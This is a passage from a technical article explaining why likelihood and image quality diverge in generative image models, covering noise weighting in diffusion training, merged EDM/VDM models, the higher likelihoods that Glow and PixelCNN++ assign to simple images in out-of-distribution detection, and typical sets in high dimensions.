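Changing the weighting alone can move both scores a long way, as it did for W-PCDM, a later cascaded diffusion model. In the CIFAR-10 results that Shen and colleagues compiled, the version weighted for likelihood scored 2.35 BPD and an FID of 6.23, while the version weighted for image quality scored 10.31 BPD and an FID of 2.42. The second version had the better FID but was useless as a compressor, since uniform guessing would score 8 BPD. Large errors at noise levels too faint to see would produce this pattern.

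### Maximizing the likelihood of noisy images

Kingma and Gao found that losses like the simplified loss are closer to maximum likelihood than they appear. Before that, the only justification for the simplified loss seemed to be its results.

A loss that gives full weight to every noise level above some threshold and none to those below it is the ELBO for images that already carry the threshold amount of noise, because the model never has to account for finer detail. Any weighting that increases with the noise is a weighted sum of such threshold weightings. Training with it is therefore equivalent to maximizing a weighted average of ELBOs, each for copies of the training images with a different amount of noise added. The slope of w(λ) determines how much each amount of noise counts. The ELBO of the clean image is also in the average, but *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024),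 which walks through the proof, notes that its weight is very small by construction.

One of the weightings that Kingma and Gao tested was

w(λ) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ − k))

This weight is close to 1 at high noise and falls towards 0 at low noise, passing ½ at λ = k. With k = 2, half of the weight in the average falls on images whose noise has a standard deviation between about 27 and 81 brightness levels. At λ = 10, where the noise is below one brightness level, the weight is only 0.0003, compared with 1 in the likelihood bound.

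They used this weighting to train diffusion models on 64×64 ImageNet. The standard noise-prediction loss gave an FID of 1.85, and the new weighting with k = 2 gave 1.68. Raising k, which shifts weight towards fainter noise, made FID steadily worse, to 1.73, 1.80 and 1.94 at k = 5. These differences are small, but all the models used the same architecture and sampler, so the usual objections to comparing FID between unlike models do not apply.

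The standard noise-prediction loss does not meet the theorem's condition, because its weighting peaks at λ = 0 and falls off on both sides. It gives the noise level at λ = 10 about 1/74 of the peak weight, but it also gives little weight to the very highest noise levels. A weighting does not have to meet the condition to produce good images. Kingma and Gao took a weighting with a similar peak from EDM, a 2022 model designed for image quality, and altered it to satisfy the theorem, and FID stayed at 1.43.

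The theorem shows that the conflict comes from applying maximum likelihood to exact 8-bit pixel values, as BPD does. Maximum likelihood can produce excellent images if the training data are noisy enough to hide the finest detail.

### Why one network struggles with both

The choice of weights matters because real networks have limited capacity and training time, so reducing the error at one noise level can increase it at another. The weights would not matter for a perfect denoiser, which would have the smallest possible error at every noise level and so minimize all of these losses at once.

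Kim, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Truncation*, studied this competition experimentally. Diffusion models cannot be trained down to zero noise, where the likelihood loss becomes unstable, so their designers set a minimum noise level. Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with four different minimums. In a second test, each network handled only the high noise levels, and the network with the lowest minimum finished every image. They computed FID from 10,000 images.

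| Minimum noise (standard deviation) | BPD | FID | FID with a shared network for low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 6.95 | not tested |
| 0.001 | 3.04 | 7.04 | 6.84 |
| 0.0001 | 2.99 | 8.17 | 8.04 |
| 0.00001 | 2.97 | 8.29 | 8.29 |

Lowering the minimum noise level always improved the likelihood and worsened FID. In the second test, all the networks had the same finishing stage, but the differences in FID barely changed. Training on extremely faint noise must therefore have made the networks worse at composing the image, which happens earlier, at high noise. In one portrait they generated, an error at high noise gave a man implausible curly hair on his forehead, and later denoising could only refine the mistake.

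Their remedy, which gives the paper its name, is to draw a new minimum noise level at random for every training batch, so some batches update the network using only high noise levels. Averaged over many batches, this is equivalent to weighting the noise levels differently. Each batch also maximizes the likelihood of images with a certain amount of noise, which anticipates Kingma and Gao's result. The method scored 3.01 BPD and an FID of 3.96 on CIFAR-10. It eased the conflict between the two scores, but models specialized for one score still did much better on it.

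### Two specialists in one model

If the conflict arises because one network has to divide its capacity, using two networks should avoid it. Esfandiari and colleagues tested this in 2025 by combining EDM with VDM, a model trained on the likelihood bound. EDM handles the high noise levels and VDM handles the low ones. Neither network needs further training.

The two models use different noise schedules, so the same step number stands for different amounts of noise. Esfandiari and colleagues aligned them by signal-to-noise ratio, whose logarithm is λ. The merged model's time runs from 1 (pure static) to 0 (almost clean) while λ rises evenly from −8.8 to 13.3. The model uses EDM when the time is above a switching point η, and VDM when it is below. At each step, the program calculates λ, finds the time that matches it in the active network's training schedule, and gives the network the noisy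 image and that time. The merged model is still a single diffusion model, so its likelihood can be computed in the usual way.

They tried a range of switching points on CIFAR-10 and 32×32 ImageNet images. The second column of the table gives each switching point as the standard deviation of the noise, in brightness levels, when VDM takes over.

| Switching point η | Noise at the switch | CIFAR-10 BPD | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet32 BPD | ImageNet32 FID |
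|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM alone | – | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.05 | 3.80 | 7.44 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.69 | 2.03 | 3.76 | 7.39 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.74 | 7.26 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 2.62 | 2.14 | 3.72 | 6.98 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 2.62 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 6.58 |
| 0.6 | 124 | 2.63 | 4.75 | 3.72 | 6.72 |
| 0.8 | 1,120 | 2.63 | 7.67 | 3.72 | 7.15 |
| VDM alone | – | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |

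On CIFAR-10, the best compromise is to switch from EDM to VDM at η = 0.3. VDM then takes over only when the noise has fallen to 4.5 brightness levels, yet the merged model keeps practically all of VDM's advantage in likelihood. Its BPD is 0.58 lower than EDM's (about 1,800 bits per image), while its FID of 2.01 is practically the same. Switching earlier, when there is more noise, changes BPD by no more than 0.02 but raises FID to 7.67, so the two scores depend on almost separate parts of the generation process.

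VDM's score is 0.57 BPD better than EDM's, and the sweep shows that this difference comes almost entirely from noise too faint to change how the picture looks. DDPM's code lengths alone could not show this. Fine detail could take up most of the code without affecting comparisons between models, because some of the bits used for it are unavoidable and the same for every model.

The results are strong evidence that the trade-off between likelihood and image quality is not inevitable. The merged model matched the better of its two parts on each score, which would have been impossible if good likelihood required poor samples. A better explanation is that each network did well at the noise levels its training emphasized. Although VDM was trained for likelihood, it was not clearly better than EDM on that measure at high noise. Using EDM for part of that range lowered BPD slightly, from 2.64 to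 2.62, though this difference is close to the measurement error.

Other results in Esfandiari and colleagues' literature survey show the same pattern. Reflected Diffusion Models reached 2.68 BPD and an FID of 2.72 on CIFAR-10 with a single model. CTM reached 2.43 BPD and an FID of 1.87, but it added a GAN loss and used mirrored training images and a different dequantization method, so its BPD is not strictly comparable.

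The merged model is limited evidence. The experiment used two datasets of tiny images and only one pair of models, both working directly on pixels. EDM and VDM differ in architecture as well as training loss, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the weighting. The merged model also contains two full networks, so the experiment does not show whether one network of ordinary size could do as well. The best switching point differs between the datasets and has to be found by trial.

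On ImageNet32, the merged model's FID of 6.58 was better than that of either part, but this may have more to do with the quality of the parts than with merging them. No trained EDM was available for that dataset, so Esfandiari and colleagues trained one themselves without tuning it. An abstract describing the same approach, *Sample Quality-Likelihood trade-off in Diffusion Models*, made the slightly weaker claim that the merged model almost reached the image quality of its better part.

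### Progress on one score without the other

Researchers who build models for likelihood still tend to neglect sample quality. Shen and colleagues built a diffusion model with the same architecture as VDM. They were aiming for likelihood and left sample quality to future work. On CIFAR-10, their model had a better likelihood than the published version of VDM (2.50 BPD against 2.65) but a worse FID (10.18 against 7.60).

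Part of their improvement came from adding a small amount of "warm-up" noise to the pixel values, in both training and testing, and starting the diffusion process from there. More warm-up noise improved BPD but made FID slightly worse. They suggest that the extra noise smooths out pixel-level fluctuations and makes training more stable.

How the likelihood was calculated made an even larger difference. With Gaussian warm-up noise, Shen and colleagues' model scored 2.69 BPD under the standard ELBO and 2.50 under their own bound. They attribute the 0.19 BPD gap to the last term of the ELBO, which turns a slightly noisy image into exact pixel values while treating the pixels as independent. The gap is larger than the whole range from VDM to their model, yet it concerns only how to count the final, invisible corrections.

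In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a diffusion model from different random starting points and averaged this ensemble's predictions at every denoising step. The "scores" of the title are these predictions, which indicate the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Averaging reduces squared error because the squared error of an average prediction is never greater than the average squared error of the individual predictions. It also improved the likelihood.

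The images did not reliably get better. With five networks on CIFAR-10, the loss fell from 0.0284 to 0.0280, but FID worsened from an average of 4.79 for the single networks to 4.98 for the ensemble. With four networks on 256×256 faces, FID improved slightly, from an average of 24.20 to 23.44, but the best single network had 21.7. The changes in loss and FID were small, and Razafindralambo and colleagues computed each FID from 10,000 images instead of the usual 50,000, so the CIFAR-10 result does not prove that the ensemble made images worse.

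Razafindralambo and colleagues tried averaging the networks' predictions during only the early, high-noise steps, but this did not beat the individual networks. This suggests that the visible quality of an image does not depend only on accuracy at high noise. One possible reason is that averaged predictions do not belong to a consistent diffusion process. They proved that adding noise to several distributions and then combining them generally gives a different result from combining them first and then adding noise. The weighting of noise levels explains much of the gap between likelihood and image quality in diffusion models, but a lower denoising error does not guarantee better pictures even when that weighting stays the same.

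### Normalizing flows and added noise

Normalizing flows are trained to maximize the likelihood of the pixel values directly. This objective has no sum over noise levels to reweight, so the only way to reduce the emphasis on fine detail is to change the data. Glow, a flow from 2018, produced better-looking images when its training images had 5 bits per colour value instead of 8, which removes the three least significant bits.

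TarFlow, a transformer-based flow that Apple researchers introduced in 2024, set records for likelihood and was the first flow on its own to produce samples comparable to those of diffusion models. To get good samples, its designers train it on images with added Gaussian noise, and a separate step removes the noise from the images it generates. This follows the same principle as Kingma and Gao's weightings, since the model maximizes the likelihood of images whose finest detail is hidden.

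TarFlow's samples also depend on guidance, a technique for pushing each image more firmly towards its intended subject. In the usual form of guidance, as Razafindralambo and colleagues describe it, the sampler aims for a distribution proportional to

p(x | y)^(1+g) / p(x)^g

where y is the subject and g sets the strength. With g above zero, this is no longer the distribution that the model learned, so the model's average test likelihood does not describe the distribution that its guided samples come from.

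STARFlow, a 2025 successor for larger images, also uses noise and guidance, but it models the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder instead of pixels. Its likelihood is a density over those codes and omits any pixel detail the autoencoder discards, so it cannot be compared with a BPD score for the original images.

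## Why simple images receive a higher likelihood

Most of the bits needed to encode almost any photograph go to fine pixel detail, but some photographs have far more of this detail than others. Plain images therefore receive a higher likelihood than busy ones, largely regardless of what they show or how well made they are.

### The cost of an unpredictable pixel

The mechanism is easiest to follow in an autoregressive model, which predicts pixel values one at a time. A value to which the model assigned probability P adds −log₂ P bits to the image's code. In a clear sky, the next value is almost always equal to its neighbour or one brightness level above or below it. If the model divides its probability equally among those three values, each pixel adds log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In gravel or fur, many more values are plausible given the surrounding pixels. If 64 values are equally likely, each pixel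 adds log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

Take two 32×32 colour images, each with 3,072 values, that contain flat and textured areas in different proportions:

| Share of flat pixels | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 1.58 + 0.1 × 6 ≈ 2.03 | about 6,225 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 1.58 + 0.9 × 6 ≈ 5.56 | about 17,075 |

The gap of about 10,850 bits makes the smoother image roughly 10³²⁶⁶ times as probable as the other.

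The subject of an image affects its likelihood much less than its texture does. Suppose that the images show 1,000 equally common classes of object. The probability p(x) of an image is an average over the classes, so it is at least one thousandth of p(x | y), the image's probability conditioned on its correct class y. Conditioning on the class can therefore shorten the code by at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, whereas replacing one textured pixel (three colour values) with a flat one shortens it by 13 bits.

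Obvious mistakes can add just as few bits. If a model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a hand having a sixth finger, a picture of such a hand takes about 20 extra bits to encode. Two more flat pixels in the background would offset them.

Diffusion models assign a higher likelihood to smooth images for a similar reason. Faint noise is easier to tell apart from a clear sky than from gravel, so the denoising errors that make up the likelihood bound are smaller for a picture of the sky.

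### House numbers and a model of animals and vehicles

Researchers came across this preference while trying to use likelihood as a safety check. A classifier can be confidently wrong about an image unlike its training data, and Bishop suggested in 1994 that a model of the training data could flag such inputs by their low likelihood. This task is now called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea with Glow, a normalizing flow. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and used it to score photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They trained another on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and used it to score the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the average BPD.

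| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Unseen images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| House numbers (left) or digits (right) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A uniform grey (left) or black (right) image | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits per image higher than it gave unseen images of animals and vehicles. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few outliers did not cause the difference. The uniform images had the highest likelihood. The models did not favour everything unfamiliar, since noise scored worse than the 8 BPD obtained by giving every pixel value equal probability.

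The effect ran in one direction only, as a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found that an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 also gave house numbers a higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not remove the effect, and stopping training early would not have helped, since house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

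Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to contrast. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. If x₀ is the shared average image and Σ a covariance matrix of pixel values, a second-order approximation gives

average log p(house numbers) − average log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

Where the log-likelihood curves downwards from x₀, images closer to x₀ score higher on average. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, for a simplified Glow that stretches space equally around every image, the predicted average log-likelihood is higher for images of house numbers, whatever values training gives the parameters. They checked the prediction by pulling pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets.

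The approximation is crude. Its final form uses only the variance of each pixel value, not the relationship between neighbouring pixels, so it cannot explain why a smooth image should receive a higher likelihood than a noisy one of equal contrast.

Newer models show the same behaviour. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias towards simple inputs in rectified flows, which turn noise into images by following a learned velocity. The bias also occurs outside images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) models electrical recordings of brain activity and reports that completely flat recordings had the highest likelihoods, while high-amplitude artefacts had particularly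 low ones.

### Likelihood and compressed file size

If likelihood mostly measures predictability, it should fall as the size of an image's compressed file grows. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, tested this with Glow and the autoregressive model PixelCNN++. They scored images from 12 datasets, all resized to 32×32 pixels with three colour channels.

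A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 assigned an average log-likelihood per dimension of −0.25 to images of a single random colour, −0.55 to handwritten digits, −1.19 to house numbers and −2.21 to CIFAR-10 test images. Traffic signs averaged −2.51 and random noise −8.22. Serrà and colleagues state their log-likelihoods in bits, but 2.21 BPD on CIFAR-10 would be better than the results of much newer models, including the 2.50 of Shen and colleagues. The figures may be in natural-log units, which would make the CIFAR-10 result 3.19 BPD. The order of the datasets is the same either way.

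These datasets differ in subject as well as complexity, so Serrà and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with images of random noise, which depict nothing. They divided each image into square blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide and filled each block with its average colour. An unaltered noise image has 3,072 independent values. Blocks two pixels wide leave 768, and a single block covering the whole image leaves three. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose with every increase in block size.

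Averaging also reduces contrast, and Nalisnick and colleagues had found that lower contrast alone raises likelihood. Random values from 0 to 255 have a standard deviation of about 74 brightness levels, while the averages of blocks eight pixels wide have a standard deviation of about 9. The pooling experiment therefore changes smoothness and contrast together. The single-colour images help to separate the two, because Serrà and colleagues drew their colours at random from the full range. These images still had the highest likelihood of the 12 datasets, so a plain image does not have to be close to grey to receive a high likelihood.

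To measure complexity, Serrà and colleagues losslessly compressed each image and divided the file size in bits by the number of pixel values. They used PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, listed from oldest to newest. The table shows Pearson correlations between this measure and log-likelihood across all the datasets, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

| Model and training data | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
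|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | −0.94 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | −0.77 | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| PixelCNN++, Fashion-MNIST | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.78 |

A compressor that had never seen the training data gave nearly the same result as the models' likelihoods. Serrà and colleagues tested how well likelihood and PNG file size each separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which for likelihood is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower likelihood than a random image from the training set. Guessing would give 0.5. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the AUROC was 0.083 for both models trained on CIFAR-10, so the house number had the higher likelihood in about 92% of pairs. PNG file size alone gave 0.077.

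Unfamiliar images still seem to receive somewhat lower likelihoods than their complexity alone would predict. Traffic signs had a larger PNG file than CIFAR-10 images in only 36% of pairs, but PixelCNN++ gave the traffic sign the lower likelihood in 60%. For celebrity faces, the figures were 41% and 62%. PNG is an imperfect measure of complexity, which may explain part of the difference. Serrà and colleagues proposed a corrected score that subtracts the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood.

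A correlation across datasets that range from single colours to pure noise may overstate how closely likelihood and simplicity agree on ordinary photographs. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, provide a more relevant test by ranking images within the CIFAR-10 test set, once from most to least likely and once from smallest to largest JPEG file. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for Image-GPT. The most likely images had smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas, and the least likely were full of texture and irregular detail.

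Different kinds of model also produced largely similar rankings. The correlation between PixelCNN++ and the diffusion model was 0.89, even though the diffusion model had been trained on 64×64 ImageNet images and was given enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Lu and colleagues also derived density-like scores from two networks that learn image features but do not generate images. I-JEPA again favoured simple images, and its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with JPEG size. DINOv2 produced a ranking almost unrelated to those of the generative models. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10.

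### How a simple dataset can outscore the training data

The formula behind average test likelihood also explains how an unfamiliar dataset can score better than the training data. Let p be the model, and let q be the distribution that some set of images comes from. Writing log p as log q − log(q/p) and averaging over images from q gives

E_q[log p(x)] = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p)

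The entropy H(q) cancels out when researchers compare models on one test set, but not when they compare different sets of images under one model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this to explain the result for house numbers. A set of images outscores the training distribution d on average whenever

H(q) + KL(q ‖ p) < H(d) + KL(d ‖ p)

The model can fit the unfamiliar images much worse than its training data and still give them a higher likelihood if their entropy is low enough.

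The entropies of real datasets are unknown, but Nalisnick and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate. A Glow trained on house numbers scored 2.057 BPD on unseen house numbers, while a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 2.389 on them. The entropy of house numbers is the same in both cases, so training on the wrong dataset increased the divergence by 0.33 BPD, or about 1,000 bits per image. But the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.464 BPD on CIFAR-10 images, which is 1.41 more than house numbers received from their own model. The house numbers' advantage from simplicity is therefore more than four times their penalty for being unfamiliar. For digits under the Fashion-MNIST model, the penalty is 0.57 BPD and the advantage from simplicity is 1.70. Both advantages only approximate the difference in entropy, because Glow fits no dataset perfectly.

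Even a perfect model can give simple images a higher likelihood. In the earlier example, a source might produce a smooth image (90% flat) only once in 10³⁰⁰⁰ images and a textured one (10% flat) otherwise. A perfect model of this source needs about 9,966 bits to encode that an image is smooth and another 6,225 to specify which smooth image it is. The total of 16,191 bits is less than the 17,075 for a textured image, so each smooth image has a higher likelihood, even though smooth images are so rare that nobody would ever see one.

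The likelihoods of individual images can overlap heavily even when the dataset averages differ, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem added a bound for random pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image. If μ is the average log-likelihood advantage of the unfamiliar images and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between paired images, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the unfamiliar image has the higher likelihood in at least a share 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs, or 89% when μ is three times σ. The bound is weak when likelihoods vary widely within each dataset, but the 92% that Serrà and colleagues measured shows that house numbers also have the higher likelihood in most individual comparisons.

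Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that this argument assumes the simple images are possible under the training distribution, however rare. If the distribution behind CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers zero probability. The divergence would then be infinite, and no reduction in entropy could compensate for it. Real models do not behave this way, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conclude that poor model fit may be part of the problem.

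### The dispute over the cause

Researchers disagree about whether simple, unfamiliar images receive a high likelihood because of the models or because of the images themselves. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropy argument, the high likelihood could be a true property of image distributions. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) takes a similar view, since a distribution may almost never produce the points where it is densest.

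Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, blame the architecture. They studied flows such as Glow and its predecessor RealNVP, which process an image through a series of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the values, x_id, unchanged and transforms the rest, x_change:

y = (x_change + t) · exp(s)

A network computes s and t from x_id. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the s values, so a large s raises it. But a large s also magnifies y, which tends to push the final noise vector away from the centre of its Gaussian and so lower the likelihood. A −t close to x_change avoids this, because it leaves little to magnify. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the layers can predict some of its pixels from the others.

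In the usual checkerboard arrangement, every pixel to be predicted has visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow trained only on images of clothing could accurately fill in the missing pixels of handwritten digits, because copying nearby colours works on both. The values of s were largest on plain backgrounds. When each layer instead had to predict one half of the image from the other, later layers still reconstructed unfamiliar digits, because earlier layers had encoded information about one half in the other and later layers decoded it.

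If these shortcuts are responsible, blocking them should change the ranking. Kirichenko and colleagues forced the information inside each layer's network through a narrow bottleneck, which made copying harder. In a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of handwritten digits below that of clothing, while the likelihood of clothing stayed about the same. The change worked less well for a flow trained on celebrity faces, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

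One experiment trained flows on 1,792 features that an ImageNet classifier had extracted from each image. For a flow trained on faces, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.063 on pixels to 0.9999 on features. For one trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.06 to 0.73. Likelihood can therefore separate images by subject when the input describes the subject. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the architecture, because the classifier discards much of the pixel detail, which also changes the entropy of each dataset.

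Coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation, since autoregressive and diffusion models don't have them. Kirichenko and colleagues claim more broadly that training does little to determine the likelihood of unfamiliar images, so it depends on the architecture. They proved that any bounded density can be altered to give arbitrarily high values to a chosen finite set of other images without changing its values on the training images.

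Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihoods to estimation error. They find it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number, though they concede that nobody can test this. On that assumption, any probability that a model gives to such images is an estimation error.

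A model can give simple images a higher likelihood than real ones by misplacing very little probability. In one example, the real data consist of one million equally likely images, and there are 10,000 simpler images that never occur. If a model moves 1% of its probability to the simpler images, each of them becomes slightly more likely than each real image, but the average negative log-likelihood on real data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. With 100 simpler images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average rises only to 13.8156 nats. Simple images are plausibly also fewer in reality, because far fewer combinations of pixel values look smooth than look textured.

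Zhang and colleagues also reversed a real model's ranking with little loss of fit. They trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST normally, then again with an extra penalty for giving digits a high likelihood. The AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of unseen clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, or about 0.02 BPD. Ordinary training had therefore produced one of many solutions that fit clothing almost equally well but rank unfamiliar images differently.

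The penalty works only on the kinds of images researchers apply it to. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on CIFAR-10 and penalized house numbers in a similar way, but the flows still gave celebrity faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images.

When a model is too simple to fit its training data, the resulting error can also raise the likelihood it assigns to unfamiliar data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives the example of a distribution whose fitted Gaussian peaks at a point highly atypical of the data, much as a single Gaussian fitted to two clusters peaks between them.

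Some models do not show the usual ranking. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reported that certain energy-based models, which score each image without making the probabilities add up to one, gave these outliers lower likelihoods. It also found that these models' densities could be inaccurate away from the training data, so a better ranking does not prove a better density estimate. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem mention a flow, confined to a thin surface in pixel space and trained on Fashion-MNIST, that correctly ranked digits lower. Their entropy identity does not directly apply to such models. *Resultant* (2024) still described the failure as unresolved.

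### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Lu and colleagues tested the role of the network by changing the training data and keeping the architecture. They trained new models on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images to which a model had given the lowest likelihood, which were also the most complex. If models favoured simple images because they had seen many of them, the preference should have weakened. Glow's ranking of the test images was practically unchanged, with a correlation of 1.00 with the original ranking, and Image-GPT's correlations were 0.80 and 0.94 at two points in training.

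They then trained on a single image, the one that all their base models had ranked least likely in the training set. The resulting rankings still correlated with the original rankings at 0.94 to 0.96 for Image-GPT and 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow. The best possible fit to one image gives no probability to any other, so the ranking of the test images must come from how the network generalizes. Even a very busy photograph contains neighbouring pixels of similar colour. A network that learns this regularity would probably predict a smooth image better than the photograph it trained on.

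This is strong evidence that a network's tendencies are enough to produce the preference. It does not show that the preference is wrong for ordinary training data, where smooth images may in fact be more probable. It would help to run the reverse experiment, training several very different architectures on the same data until they had the same average test likelihood. If they all ranked unfamiliar images by complexity, no particular architecture could be responsible. Different rankings would mean that the data had not determined them. Kirichenko and colleagues' bottleneck comes close to such a test, but Zhang and colleagues note that this change to the flows worsened their likelihood.

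Separating estimation error from a true property of images is harder, because it depends on the source of the images. In the example with smooth and textured images, a model that gives the smooth ones a total probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ could be exactly right or completely wrong. A source that produces smooth images at that rate and one that never produces them would in practice yield the same training and test sets. Neither experiments on the model nor a larger collection of photographs could show which source it had learned from.

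Researchers could settle the question for artificial images by using a program to generate textured pictures, with plain ones either excluded or included at a known rate. They could then compare the likelihoods from trained models with the true probabilities. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted the samples worse than the pretrained one (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but was better at detecting celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. However, the pretrained Glow already favours smooth images, so this experiment cannot show whether the true distribution of real photographs does too.

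The dispute concerns images that the training distribution may never produce. It does not affect the ranking of a clear sky above gravel when both occur in the training data, because a perfect model would also give the sky a higher likelihood. It also does not affect the ranking of a model's own samples by likelihood, since every sample is possible under the model that generated it.

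## Why the most likely image is not a typical one

A model can give an image a very high likelihood and still never generate it. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model of clothing gave its highest likelihood to an all-black image, but *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* notes that nobody has seen the model generate one. This is possible because the share of samples that fall in a region depends on its size as well as its density:

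share of samples = average density in the region × volume of the region

In thousands of dimensions, volumes differ so much that they can outweigh almost any advantage in density.

### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

The standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32×32 colour image, is simple enough to work out exactly. To sample from it, a program draws each coordinate independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density at a point x is

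log p(x) = −(3,072/2) · log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where this distance is zero.

The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 3,072 independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 3,072 and standard deviation about 78. Samples therefore lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre, and nearly all are between 53 and 58. Their log-density averages 1,536 nats below the peak, with a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. The density at the peak is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical sample, but the peak is about 39 standard deviations above the average log-density, so in practice no sample comes near it.

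At half the samples' usual distance from the centre, the density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher than where the samples lie. But a ball of that radius has 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, times less volume than one that reaches the samples. The loss of volume outweighs the gain in density, so fewer than one sample in 10⁴²⁴ falls inside the smaller ball.

The typical set is the region that contains almost all the samples. Information theory defines it through the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over samples. For a single image, the condition is

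|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some tolerance ε. For the standard Gaussian, the left side equals ½ · |3,072 − ‖x‖²|, so the typical set is a thin shell around the centre. A tolerance of 118 nats takes in about 99.7% of samples, while the centre misses the target by 1,536.

If the centre of the Gaussian is a uniform grey image, every sample looks like static. But an image in the shell need not look like a sample. Changing every coordinate from 0 to 1 gives a slightly brighter uniform image whose log-density is almost exactly average. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) therefore warns that a vector's length alone cannot show that it is typical. *StressDream* (2026) adds that a typical sample has to match the distribution on many statistics, not just likelihood.

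### Too few smooth images to matter

The same reasoning applies to image models. There are 256³, or about 2²⁴, images of a single colour. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.589 BPD on uniform grey, or a probability of about 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁹. If every single-colour image were as likely as that, their total probability would be about 2⁻¹⁷⁸⁵, or 10⁻⁵³⁷. Each one would be about 10²⁶⁵⁹ times as likely as an average CIFAR-10 photograph, but in practice the model would never generate any of them. Such images would make up 1% of the samples only if there were about 2¹⁸⁰² of them.

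House numbers are far more varied than single-colour images, but the model doesn't generate them either. It would take about 2⁷³³⁹ images at their average of 2.389 BPD to make up all of the model's probability. Nobody can count the images that look like house numbers, but their absence from the samples implies that together they have only a tiny share of that probability.

### Density and local dimension

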